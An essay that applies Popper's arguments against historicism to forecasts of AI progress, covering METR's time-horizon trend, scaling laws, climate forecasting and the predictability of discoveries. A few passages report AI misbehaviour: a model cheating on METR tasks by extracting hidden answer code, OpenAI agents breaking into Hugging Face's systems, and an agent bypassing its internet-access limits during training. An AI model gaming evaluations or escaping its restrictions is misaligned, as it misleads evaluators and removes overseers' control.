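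The shape of the curve isn't much help in predicting when the trend will end, either. METR found that an exponential fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a definite date. It didn't use a logistic curve, which grows exponentially at first and then levels off, because it had seen no sign of slowing. The early part of a logistic curve looks just like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data would give very different ceilings. This supports Popper's point that a trend is not a law. Until growth begins to slow, we cannot tell from data on past models whether the trend is about to end or will run for another ten years. To find out, we have to look at the causes.

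Extending the trend has already produced one forecast in 2026 that proved too low. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a METR staff member recalls forecasting the horizon for the end of the year. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours. Because progress might have sped up, the forecaster raised the median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th percentile of about 40. Claude Opus 4.6 was then released, two and a half months after Opus 4.5, with a horizon of about 12 hours. The faster trend since 2024 would have put it at a little under ten hours, and the slower long-run trend at about seven. It solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and the forecaster no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks ten months later.

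But this doesn't prove that the faster trend is right. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The bottom is slightly below the estimate for Opus 4.5, so it is possible, though very unlikely, that there was no progress between the two models. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy".

### The limits of the measurement

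Part of the trend's slope comes from METR's choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks for the January update, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, and that since 2024 from 109 to 89, although no AI model had changed. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35 and 57 per cent, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent, which made the line between them steeper. METR thinks the new tasks are better, but says they probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty and so reflect a slightly different trend.

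The data are weakest for long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR timed people on only five of those and estimated the other 26. In March it corrected a statistical mistake in its fits, though this seems to have made little difference to the slope. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* gives later doubling times, based on METR's files, of about 188 days overall and 129 since 2023. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Both ends of the two-year extrapolation, 70 hours and 1,600 hours, are well above that limit, so METR could not have used these tasks to tell which was right.

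Cheating by newer models has also made measurement harder. In June METR (2026) tried to measure the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it was much longer if runs in which the model cheated counted as successes rather than failures. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

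On 20 November METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying an account in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. But models did worse where the work required judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

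These results matter to forecasters because the trend was measured on tasks that a computer can mark. Companies have improved their models' coding and mathematics partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and the training rewards the ones that work. This is harder when nobody can quickly tell whether an attempt worked. A forecast that AI will take over AI research assumes that progress on checkable tasks will carry over to tasks that are harder to check, and METR's curve provides no evidence about that.

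OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that its agents' success rate on real tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 per cent in March 2026 to 46 per cent in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The agents still failed more than half of the tasks in both groups. Their success rate also varied by type of work. It was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs but 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models.

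*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes a much harsher comparison, using an 80 per cent success rate. It finds that agents reach that rate on tasks of around nine minutes inside Google and about 16 minutes inside OpenAI, while the horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 41 and 33 times longer. It also reports that OpenAI's real horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than such extrapolations implied.

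I'm not sure the growth was slow by every measure. If success on OpenAI's four-to-eight-hour tasks rose evenly from 13 to 35 per cent, it reached 23 per cent in about June, which is how well agents had done in March on tasks half as long. On that assumption, the length of task they could do at that success rate doubled in roughly three months, about as fast as METR's steepest trend. The rise may not have been even, and the result might be quite different for the easier tasks on which agents succeed 80 per cent of the time. Still, the same company's data seem to show a fast trend at one success rate and a slow trend at another, so it is hard to say what "the" trend is, let alone when it will reach a given level.

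### What the trend depends on

Popper's remedy was to imagine conditions under which a trend would disappear. The time horizon has grown because of several conditions, any of which could change: companies have bought more chips, investors have paid for them, researchers have found better algorithms, there has been enough training data, and governments and company managers have allowed the training to go ahead.

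Investment is an unusual condition for the trend because many investors are watching the trend itself. According to *How do you measure an AI boom?*, companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and chips in the hope of keeping it rising. If investors lost confidence in the trend, they might cut their funding and the trend might flatten, even if the technology had not changed.

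Reinforcement learning probably explains some of the faster growth since 2024, when the first "reasoning" models appeared. Companies at first used little computing power for it, so they could multiply that amount many times over in a short period. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of total computing power, its use can grow only about as fast as the total. If this explanation is right, the 89-day doubling time depends partly on that share continuing to rise, and the rise will end. Some observers expected it to end in 2026 or 2027.

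But another condition has changed in the opposite direction: AI systems now do much of the work of developing AI. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) recounts how four METR researchers spent 11 weeks examining this at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times the rate between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to the use of AI, though it thought this figure very uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

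The evidence for this is weaker than the conclusion suggests. Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information from METR's report, removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. METR also warned that the index it used measures tasks that are easy to check, and that growth in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. This doesn't necessarily contradict METR, because a company can spend more on staff and experiments without training its models on more compute, but it makes the 80 per cent figure seem less reliable.

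If METR is right, a forecaster who had extended Anthropic's earlier trend from October 2025 would have been wrong by a factor of two within a year, because the trend had begun to change one of its own causes. The new rate can't simply be extended either, because it also depends on conditions, one of which is that the remaining research consists largely of work that AI does well. Mother Jones quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying only that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months, but said that it had no confidence in this conclusion and that its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the study.

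Permission to train also changed in 2026. In July, during a test, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* that it then paused some of the reinforcement learning for its newest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic says in an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, one of OpenAI's agents bypassed the limits on its internet access during training. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI had announced a pause in all other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models that involved tools. OpenAI also dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

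Pauses this short have little direct effect. If all progress had stopped for two weeks while the horizon was doubling every 89 days, the horizon would have been about 10 per cent lower than otherwise, and every later point on the curve would have come two weeks late. *AI #196* mentions that OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by late November. But the pauses matter to the argument because they were decisions. The fits in METR's January table use only release dates and horizons, so anyone who extended them was assuming, probably without thinking about it, that companies would go on training as fast as they could.

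How long companies will do so is now a political question. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for all the leading laboratories to slow down together. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Donald Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang did not. Nobody can predict the outcome of that disagreement from a chart of past models.

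Popper's charge that historicists lack imagination only partly applies to AI forecasters. They often imagine changes in the conditions of change, such as AI speeding up its own development or a chip shortage. They seem to have thought less about people deciding to stop AI development, as the AI Futures Project has admitted of its own forecasts. This may be because technical conditions are easier to model than political ones.

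### Are scaling laws closer to Popper's laws?

AI researchers do have some results that they call laws. A scaling law states how a language model's error depends on its size and on the amount of text used in training. The error measures how badly the model predicts the next word of a text. Researchers at OpenAI published laws of this kind in 2020, and in 2022 a team at DeepMind under Jordan Hoffmann published an influential version:

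L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's error, N is its number of adjustable parameters, and D is the amount of text it is trained on. E is the error that would remain however large the model and its data became. The team estimated the other constants from many training runs, and found α to be about 0.34 and β about 0.28. The computing power needed for training is roughly proportional to N times D, so if a company uses 16 times as much to train a model four times as large on four times as much text, the two shrinking terms each fall by about a third.

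A scaling law looks much like Popper's law about threads. It covers every model of a certain kind, including those not yet trained, so other people can test it by training one and may find that it fails. Hoffmann's team found that the advice drawn from the 2020 laws was wrong, and that companies had been making their models too large for the amount of text they used. Most importantly, a scaling law contains no dates. METR's chart has time on its horizontal axis, but a scaling law would be just as true if everyone stopped training models for a century.

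A scaling law is weaker than a law of physics because nobody has derived its constants from a deeper theory, and they change with the design of the network and the kind of text. The restriction to one kind of network doesn't seem to me a serious problem, since Popper's own example of a law covers only threads of one structure. Extrapolation is a more serious problem. An engineer who knows that a thread breaks at one pound has broken many threads at about that weight, whereas AI companies use scaling laws to predict the performance of models much larger than any they have trained.

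Even if a scaling law holds perfectly, it doesn't give a date. Someone who wanted to derive one would need an argument like this:

1. A model with N parameters, trained on an amount D of text, will have error L.
2. A model with error L can do all the intellectual work that a person can do.
3. By 2030 some company will have trained a model with N parameters on an amount D of text.
4. Therefore, by 2030, AI will do all the intellectual work that a person can do.

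Only the first step is a scaling law. For the second, nobody has a law connecting a model's skill at predicting words to the jobs it can do, and the reinforcement learning that has driven much recent progress comes after the stage that the formula describes. The third corresponds to the physician's diagnosis, except that it is about the future. Forecasters have to base it on trends in spending, chip production and the supply of text, and assume that nobody stops the run. Better algorithms would also reduce the N and D that a company needs, but their improvement is another trend, which depends on researchers continuing to have good ideas.

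According to *AI #196*, OpenAI recently published figures showing how the "perplexity" of its models after their initial training has improved over time, and asked other companies to do the same. Perplexity is the error L on a different scale, so the figures show a trend in the same quantity that scaling laws describe. A model with a perplexity of eight is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. *AI #197* explains that OpenAI offers the measure as a way to understand progress and help pace it. A trend may be enough for that purpose, because people who want to control the speed of something mainly need to know its current speed. To predict perplexity in 2028, they would also have to know how much computing power OpenAI will use until then and how good its algorithms will be.

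### Climate forecasts and AI forecasts

If long-range forecasts need laws, why do people trust forecasts of the climate in 2100? Vaden Masrani, who blogs as vmasrani and had accused longtermists of historicism, argued about this with Max Daniel, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. Daniel thought that predicting the arrival of dangerous AI may be harder than predicting the climate in 2100, but that the two problems differ "in degree but not in kind". In his view, forecasters can use laws and trends in both cases. They can say, for example, that if Moore's law continues, a brain's worth of computing power will cost a certain amount by a certain year. Popper allows predictions that certain developments will take place under certain conditions, and Daniel didn't see why longtermists couldn't manage with those.

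Masrani replied that climate and AI forecasts differ in kind, because climate forecasts rest on laws and AI forecasts rest on trends, and trends stop. He took his slogan, "trend is not destiny", from Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism*, a blog post about section 28 of Popper's book. As the basis for climate forecasts, he pointed to the greenhouse effect and the nineteenth-century Clausius–Clapeyron relation, which implies that warmer air can hold more water vapour. Water vapour is a greenhouse gas, so the relation explains why the warming caused by carbon dioxide leads to further warming.

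Masrani's premise about the climate is only partly true. Physical laws connect the amount of greenhouse gas in the air to warming. But the temperature in 2100 also depends on how much gas people emit before then, and so on population, economic growth, batteries and treaties. Daniel made this point himself. If Popper's argument ruled out planning for AI because nobody can predict future technology, it would rule out planning for climate change as well. Masrani's own evidence also suggests that physical laws are not enough to predict the climate in detail. He quotes the forecaster Nate Silver, who says that the UN's climate panel treated only two of its findings as absolutely certain: that the greenhouse effect exists, and that more greenhouse gas will strengthen it and raise temperatures. In a 2008 survey that Silver cites, only 19 per cent of climate scientists thought that computer models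 did a good job of predicting sea levels fifty years ahead. Because emissions depend on what people do, climate scientists calculate warming separately for several assumed paths of emissions.

Masrani is mostly right that forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive rest on trends, and the scaling laws don't change this much. But he goes too far when he calls "we will have AGI in the next 50 years" a completely nonsensical prediction. He wrote this when GPT-3 was a recent model. By late 2026 AI agents could do nearly half of a set of real research tasks that take a person two to four hours. People still disagree about whether and when AGI will arrive, but it is hard to maintain that the prediction makes no sense. He also allows people to extrapolate trends, provided they don't do it "arbitrarily far into the future". That exception applies much better to forecasts a year or two ahead, such as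 Kokotajlo's for 2028, than to longtermists' estimates of how many people will live over the next billion years.

*The Population Bomb* is a good example for Masrani. Its prediction of famines in the 1970s treated a trend as absolute, because it assumed that population would keep growing exponentially and that there would be no technological or social progress to feed people. *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 study that warned of a sudden decline in population and industry by 2072, is a weaker example. He quotes two of its conclusions: that the decline will happen if growth trends do not change, and that people could change the trends and reach a stable state. The study's computer model may have been poor, but these conclusions have the conditional form that Popper accepted. Masrani makes the same mistake with Daniel's sentence about Moore's law, which he treats as a claim that the trend will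 continue, although it begins with "if".

Daniel is right that climate and AI forecasts have the same structure, since both combine general knowledge with assumptions about what people will do. But calling the difference one of degree understates it. Climate scientists have well-tested knowledge of how emissions cause warming, which is the link that matters most to a government. They can estimate how much cooler the world would be if people emitted less, even though they can't predict how much people will emit. The corresponding link in AI runs from things a government could limit, such as computing power, to the chance of a catastrophe. Forecasters have some evidence about part of this link, because they can estimate how limits on computing power would slow AI progress, but they have no tested law connecting more capable AI to harm.

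I think Daniel is right that conditional predictions are enough for planning, and Popper would have agreed. Planners still need a rough idea of how likely the conditions are when they can't control them, but that is true of all planning. The problem is with the conditional predictions now available. Daniel's example about Moore's law has the same weakness as Anthropic's forecast for 2027, since no government can decide that the trend will continue. Planners want to know how much the risk of a catastrophe would fall if governments capped the size of training runs. Daniel shows that Popper's arguments don't rule out such a prediction, but someone still has to find the evidence for it.

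## Whether the growth of knowledge can be predicted

Trends in AI depend partly on researchers continuing to have good ideas. Popper thought that nobody can predict new ideas, even in principle, which would make this condition different from investment or the supply of chips. If he was right, AI forecasts have a limit that better data will not remove.

### The argument of the 1957 preface

Popper's preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, which also opens the Spanish edition, *La miseria del historicismo* (1972), begins with an admission. The original paper had shown that historicism is a poor method that bears no fruit, but it had not refuted historicism. He says he has since found a refutation, and he gives it in five steps:

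1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of human history.
2. We cannot predict, by rational or scientific methods, how our scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore, we cannot predict the future course of human history.
4. Therefore, there can be no "theoretical history", a science of historical development that would support predictions as theoretical physics does.
5. Therefore, historicists have the wrong aim, and historicism collapses.

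Popper thinks everyone must accept that knowledge influences history, even people who regard ideas as a by-product of material development. He thinks we can't predict new knowledge because "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?* gives the example of the internet. If someone in 1957 had had a clear idea of the internet and how it would work, it would have been part of the knowledge of 1957.

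McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, uses the economist Thomas Malthus to show how unforeseen knowledge can make a forecast wrong. Malthus expected mass starvation because population was growing and resources were finite. He could not have known what people would later learn about producing food, managing land and controlling births.

Popper says his argument rules out predictions of historical developments only to the extent that new knowledge may influence them, so economists and other social scientists can still test their theories with conditional predictions.

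Given this limit, the third step is too strong. The first two steps show only that we can't predict the parts of history that depend on new knowledge, not that its whole course is unpredictable. In *Ignoramus et ignorabimus*, an essay for Popper's ninetieth birthday, the Czech sociologist Petrusek (1991) argues that only the everyday, repetitive side of social life is predictable.

New knowledge can strongly influence events without making them unpredictable. Chance decides every spin of a roulette wheel, but a casino can predict its yearly takings quite well because there are so many spins. Discoveries might average out in the same way if they were all small and numerous, but some have very large effects. Scientists discovered nuclear fission at the end of 1938, and less than seven years later two atomic bombs had destroyed two cities. Popper's argument therefore works only if the influence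 of new knowledge is uneven as well as strong, which seems true of history as a whole but not of every part of it.

The philosopher Alexander Rosenberg addressed the general problem in *Scientific innovation and the limits of social scientific prediction* (1993). He cites a 1985 book in which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and two colleagues forecast the political future of Hong Kong, which Britain had just agreed to return to China. Popper's argument probably does little to undermine such a forecast, because what happened to Hong Kong depended much more on what the Chinese government wanted than on scientific discoveries.

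### Knowing that a discovery will come

Critics have mostly attacked the claim that we cannot predict new knowledge. Peter Urbach criticized Popper's arguments in "Is Any of Popper's Arguments Against Historicism Valid?" (1978), and Peter Clark, in *Popper on Determinism* (1995), thought Urbach's criticism effective.

*Popper and the Course of History*, an article in Mises Wire, objects that Popper makes his claim true by definition. He uses "future knowledge" to mean what people will know later and don't know now, so nobody can know it now. But that doesn't show that any such knowledge will exist. The article compares Popper to a professor who tells his students that they can't know the answers to questions they don't know the answers to, which is true but doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions.

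Popper has a fairly good reply. His sentence about tomorrow begins "if there is such a thing as growing human knowledge", so he was assuming that knowledge grows, not trying to prove it, and the critic would bet on the same assumption. But the objection does show that Popper was wrong to say his refutation rests on "strictly logical reasons", because our evidence that knowledge will keep growing in surprising ways comes from the past.

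The same critic points out that Popper could be right and Marx could still be right about capitalism, because even if we can't know all the important developments of the future, we may know one of them. A follower of Popper would probably answer that some new discovery might save capitalism, so nobody can be sure it will collapse. But a new discovery might upset almost any forecast. To use the argument against a particular forecast, someone has to show that new knowledge could plausibly change the outcome, as it did for Malthus's forecast.

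Another objection matters more for AI, though the Mises Wire critic only mentions it in passing. At the beginning of the twentieth century, some people predicted television without knowing how to make a television set. They knew roughly what the missing knowledge would let people do. In *The Grounds for Anti-Historicism* (1995), Graham Macdonald mentions a similar defence of social prediction by Margaret Gilbert and Fred Berger, who emphasised the type of future knowledge involved.

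A forecaster might want to know what a discovery will be, when someone will make it, how many discoveries there will be, or how they will affect society. Popper's remark that we cannot know today what we will only learn tomorrow applies clearly only to the first question. A patent official can estimate how many applications will arrive next year without being able to describe any of the inventions. A surgeon in 1920, before penicillin was discovered, could have explained how a drug that killed bacteria in the blood without harming the patient would change her work.

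The surgeon can do this because she describes the discovery by its effects. She could not have listed the effects of the laser, because nobody had thought of wanting one. Knowing what a drug would do also doesn't tell her whether it will take ten years or a hundred to find.

The philosopher Herbert Marcuse, who reviewed Popper's book in Partisan Review (1959), argued that scientific knowledge has changed history only when it met the needs and abilities of a society. He thought that these show up as trends anyone can observe, and that historical prediction is never more than extending such trends. His argument is a good reason to expect AI companies to adopt any useful discovery about training quickly, but it doesn't help much in predicting when someone will make the discovery. A need can go unmet for a long time, as the need for a cure for dementia has.

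### The proof about self-prediction

Popper admitted that his sentence about tomorrow was not a proof. He said he had a proof, but it was complicated and he wouldn't be surprised if someone found a simpler one. He published a version in a 1950 paper on indeterminism in physics, but was soon dissatisfied with it. He gave a fuller one in *The Open Universe*, which he had largely finished by 1962 but didn't publish until 1982.

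In *The Open Universe*, Popper argued against an idea of the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who imagined an intelligence that could calculate the whole future because it knew all the laws of physics and the position and velocity of every particle. Popper wanted to show that physics gives us no reason to believe the future could be calculated this way, even if Newton was right and nothing happens by chance. The biologist John Maynard Smith explains one of Popper's reasons in his London Review of Books review. A tiny difference in the present can lead to an enormous difference later, so nobody can say in general how precisely we must measure the present to predict the future to a given accuracy.

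Popper's other reason is that no scientific predictor, "whether a human scientist or a calculating machine", can predict its own future results. Suppose a computer is set on Monday to predict everything it will have worked out by Friday. It has to do the work to find out, and if it finishes on Friday, it is too late for a prediction. If it reaches one of the results on Wednesday, that result dates from Wednesday, not Friday, and the computer still can't predict what else it will work out in the remaining two days. Popper says the predictor gets its answer only after the event, when its prediction has become a "retrodiction".

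This is only the idea behind the proof. Takács writes in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will* that the 1950 version depends on Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent set of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable. Takács also reports that the philosopher Gijsbers (2023) derives a similar result from a theorem by Alan Turing about computer programs.

Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If such a program existed, someone could write a second program that used the first to forecast whether the second would stop. The second program would then run for ever if the forecast was that it would stop, and stop if the forecast was that it would run for ever. The forecast would be wrong either way, so the first program cannot exist.

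Takács describes a computer with complete knowledge of physics and unlimited computing power that has to predict whether a red or a blue bulb will light at noon. It makes its prediction by pressing a red or a blue button at 11:59. A simple circuit detects which button it pressed and lights the bulb of the other colour. The computer cannot press the right button, even if it knows exactly how the circuit works.

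### Outsiders and probabilities

The light-bulb machine shows less than it seems to, because the computer could be right if it wrote its prediction on paper and hid it until one o'clock. Takács reports that Rummens and Cuypers (2010) found that a paradox of this kind arises only if the predictor is part of the same physical world, the system learns of the prediction, and the system then does the opposite.

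Takács replies, following Popper, that once a prediction affects the system, the predictor and the system become one larger system, so the predictor is trying to predict itself. This is a good reply for predictors who can't help affecting what they predict, but it doesn't apply to the hidden piece of paper. In *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability*, Syrakos (2024) thinks the paradox shows only the obvious fact that nobody can predict something while acting to disprove the prediction. Scientists rarely try to make forecasts about their discoveries fail, so we can learn little about the growth of knowledge from the light bulbs.

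The argument about the computer on Monday doesn't need a contrary machine, and Popper extends it to societies of predictors that predict one another. If all the world's scientists and computers count as one predictor, they cannot work out in advance everything they will later know. But one part of a society can predict what another will learn. A mathematics teacher can predict that her pupils will soon discover that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees, because she already knows it. A company that has found a better way to train AI and kept it secret can predict that its rivals will find it. Outside forecasters can't do this, so employees of the leading companies may be better placed than the public to predict such discoveries.

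The proof is also about predicting all of one's future results. A chemist who plans to weigh a sample next month knows that she will then know its weight, though she doesn't know the number. Showing that she can never predict an important result would take a further argument.

The proof also doesn't rule out probabilities. Maynard Smith describes Popper as claiming that no calculator can predict its own future "with certainty". A forecaster who gives a 60 per cent chance that a malaria vaccine that works for life will exist by 2040 doesn't claim to know how it will work, and nothing in Popper's proof shows that her probabilities can't be good ones.

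McDonough suggests that Popper's real reason for thinking knowledge unpredictable was his indeterminism, the view that history doesn't always follow fixed laws. Popper compared the world to clouds, which are irregular and hard to predict, and thought that even clocks may be a little like clouds. His indeterminism may explain why the conclusion appealed to him, but he meant the proof to work even if everything followed fixed laws, so someone who rejects indeterminism still has to answer it.

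### Forecasting new knowledge about AI

New knowledge spoiled Malthus's forecast, which was about something else. But a timeline claim is about new knowledge itself, and this looks like the worst possible case for a forecaster, who has to predict when people will know how to build a certain kind of machine.

Popper's argument doesn't make forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) incoherent, because forecasters define AGI by what it can do, as the early prophets of television did. People may also already have most of the knowledge they need to build it. If today's methods would produce AGI given enough chips, its arrival would depend mainly on money and factories, and Popper's argument would rule out very little.

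Nobody knows whether today's methods are enough to build AGI. To be sure that they are, a researcher would need to know most of what building it takes. A forecaster therefore has to guess how many discoveries are missing without being able to list them.

Researchers usually measure how quickly AI algorithms have improved by estimating how much the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls each year. If it falls by a factor of 3 each year, a training run that needed 9,000 chips two years ago would need 1,000 to get the same result in the same time now. These are estimates of how fast knowledge grows, and researchers can make them without knowing what the next improvement will be.

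Published estimates range from a factor of about 3 per year to about 60, depending on the author and the measure. The earlier estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) is near the bottom of this range. A company can match last year's best model by using better algorithms, using better data, and training on that model's answers. An estimate that counts all three will usually be higher than one that compares algorithms on the same text.

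The gap widens over two years, when a factor of 3 becomes 9 and a factor of 60 becomes 3,600. Popper's argument doesn't explain the gap, because the disagreement is partly about what has already happened and what to count as progress. Better measurement could reduce that disagreement. Researchers would have to agree on the past rate before they reached the problem that interested Popper, whether the rate will continue.

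There is some reason to expect progress at a steady rate for a while. If progress comes from many small improvements, one disappointing idea doesn't matter much. A steady rate would be a good basis for predicting the cost of training next year's models, but a bad one for predicting the arrival of a new method as important as reinforcement learning has been since 2024.

### When AI does the research

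AI companies now report that AI does a substantial part of their research. METR studied one of these companies, Anthropic, and found that its models were improving about twice as fast as before.

Estimates of how fast algorithms improve range from 3-fold a year, or about 1.6 doublings, to 60-fold, or about 5.9 doublings, which is nearly four times as many. This gap is larger than the speed-up METR found at Anthropic, though METR measured performance on tasks, not the efficiency of algorithms.

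Automating research could make some of it more predictable. A company can count its agents, track the computing power they use, and measure how often they succeed at each kind of task. With thousands of agents working on well-defined problems, successes and failures would average out. A research manager with these figures could probably predict next month's output better than the manager of a dozen human scientists could.

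Popper included calculating machines among his predictors, so his argument applies to the discoveries themselves, however intelligent the machines become. Suppose a company asks its research agents what they will have discovered by next December. If the agents can describe a discovery in full, they have already made it. The company has that discovery early, but it still doesn't know what will come after it.

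AI that does AI research adds another difficulty, because it affects its own rate of improvement. Suppose three forecasters agree that algorithmic efficiency has just begun a doubling that will take eight months. They disagree only about how long each later doubling will take compared with the one before.

| Length of each later doubling | Improvement after one year | After two years | After three years |
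|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent longer than the last | 2.8 times | 6.7 times | 15 times |
| The same | 2.8 times | 8 times | 23 times |
| 20 per cent shorter than the last | 3.0 times | 17 times | about 1,300 times |

After one year, the three forecasts are too close to tell apart with measurements as uncertain as today's, but after three years they differ by a factor of almost ninety. The trend in the last row can't continue for long, because the improvement would become infinite after 40 months. Something would slow it before then, such as a shortage of chips or good ideas, and the forecaster would need to know what that would be and when it would happen.

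This resembles Popper's objection to Laplace that small differences in the present can become very large later. It differs from the problem of self-prediction and seems more serious here. It arises even if the forecaster knows no future algorithms. Automation therefore probably makes research more predictable over a few months and less predictable over several years, unless the doublings are getting longer, in which case forecasts would spread out much less.

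### Conditional forecasts depend on discoveries too

Popper's argument allows conditional predictions only to the extent that new knowledge won't influence the outcome. A forecast that specifies exactly what governments will do can still depend on what researchers will discover.

Suppose a forecaster is considering a five-year pause in training the most powerful AI systems. She thinks the risk of a catastrophe is 2 per cent if researchers find a reliable way to check what an AI is trying to do before anyone builds a dangerous one, and 10 per cent if they don't. Without a pause, she gives them a 20 per cent chance of finding it in time. With a pause, she gives them 50 per cent. Her two estimates are

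without a pause: (0.2 × 2) + (0.8 × 10) = 8.4 per cent,

with a pause: (0.5 × 2) + (0.5 × 10) = 6 per cent.

The 2.4-percentage-point difference comes entirely from the higher chance of a discovery, so she would have no reason to recommend the pause if it did not help researchers find the method. "If governments pause, the risk falls to 6 per cent" is the kind of conditional prediction Popper accepted, but her whole case for the pause depends on predicting the growth of knowledge.

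How long a limit on computing power works also depends on discoveries. Suppose a government caps training runs at a tenth of the computing power that a dangerous model would need with today's algorithms. If algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year, a company could build that model under the cap after about two years. If they become 60 times as efficient each year, the company could do so after about seven months. The cap would probably slow this improvement, because researchers need computing power for their experiments, but a forecaster would have to estimate by how much.

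The effects of other policies depend less on new knowledge. A government could require companies to protect their models from theft with methods that security engineers already use. Someone might invent a new way of breaking in, but an estimate of the rule's effect next year can rest mostly on how well those methods work now. Making a forecast conditional on a policy removes the uncertainty about what the government will do. How much uncertainty about discoveries remains depends on the policy and on how far ahead the forecast extends.

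The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Popper used the same argument against large-scale social planning. Planners have to account for future knowledge, and they can't plan adequately for advances that nobody expects. A government that caps computing power for twenty years has to guess at twenty years of discoveries, but if it reviews the cap every year, it has to guess only one year ahead and can correct the cap when it guesses wrong.

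## Technological prediction and piecemeal social engineering

A government that caps computing power and reviews the cap every year relies on predictions about what the cap will do. Popper called such predictions technological, and in section 15 of *The Poverty of Historicism* he uses a typhoon as an example to explain them.

Popper calls a forecast that a typhoon is coming a prophecy, because it concerns "an event which we can do nothing to prevent". He says such a forecast may be of the greatest practical value, because people can take shelter in time. His example of a technological prediction is that a shelter will withstand the typhoon only if it is built in a certain way, for instance with "ferro-concrete buttresses on its north side". This prediction is technological because people can use it to get a result they want.

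Popper uses the word "prophecy" a little differently here than in the 1948 address. There he complains that prophets cannot derive their forecasts from laws and known conditions. Meteorologists do derive typhoon forecasts from physics and from measurements of the air and sea, and Popper calls such a forecast a prophecy only because nobody can stop the storm. Whether a forecast has good grounds is therefore a separate question from whether people have power over the event. Marx's forecast of revolution had poor grounds, whoever had power over the event. A predicted date for the arrival of advanced AI is open to doubt on both counts.

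Popper adds that almost all of physics, apart from astronomy and meteorology, makes technological predictions, and he connects this with experiment. An engineer can build several shelters and see which ones collapse, while an astronomer can only observe. Historicists put social scientists in the astronomer's position because they think experiments on society are useless or impossible. If they are right, social scientists can offer only prophecy, so Popper has to show that reformers can experiment.

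### Rules about what people cannot do

In section 20, Popper points out that we can restate any law of nature as a claim that something cannot happen. His most everyday example is "You can't carry water in a sieve." The law of conservation of energy becomes "You cannot build a perpetual motion machine", and the law of entropy becomes a rule that nobody can build a machine that is 100 per cent efficient. An engineer who knows the entropy rule will try to reduce her engine's losses rather than eliminate them.

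Popper thought social scientists could look for rules of the same kind. Knowt's *Popper 1944*, a set of study notes on these chapters, lists his examples. One is that a government cannot put tariffs on farm goods and also lower the cost of living. Another is "You cannot have full employment without inflation", and a third is that every revolution provokes a reaction. He offers these as the sort of hypothesis that reformers should discuss, and some may well be false.

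Because such a rule forbids something, one exception refutes it. In 2019 fewer than 4 per cent of American workers were unemployed, and prices rose by about 2 per cent. Whether this refutes the rule that full employment is impossible without inflation depends on whether 4 per cent unemployment counts as full employment and a 2 per cent price rise counts as inflation. An economist has to set both thresholds before anyone can test the rule, and if she sets them after seeing the data, she can always choose ones that save it.

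Popper's list consists of proposed sociological laws, and he denied only that there is a law for the whole course of history. The Marxist philosopher George Novack overlooks this in *Understanding History*, where he presents Popper as the leading spokesman for people who doubt that there are sociological laws.

Mises Institute's *Friday Philosophy* gives the accepted kind of prediction the form "if you want A, do B", which someone can test by doing B and seeing whether A happens. The shelter rule is slightly different, because the engineer claims that a shelter needs buttresses to survive, not that buttresses are enough. Only a shelter that survived without buttresses would refute her. Reformers need both kinds of rule, and evidence for one is often useless for the other. Even if every shelter without buttresses has collapsed, builders don't know whether a shelter with them will survive.

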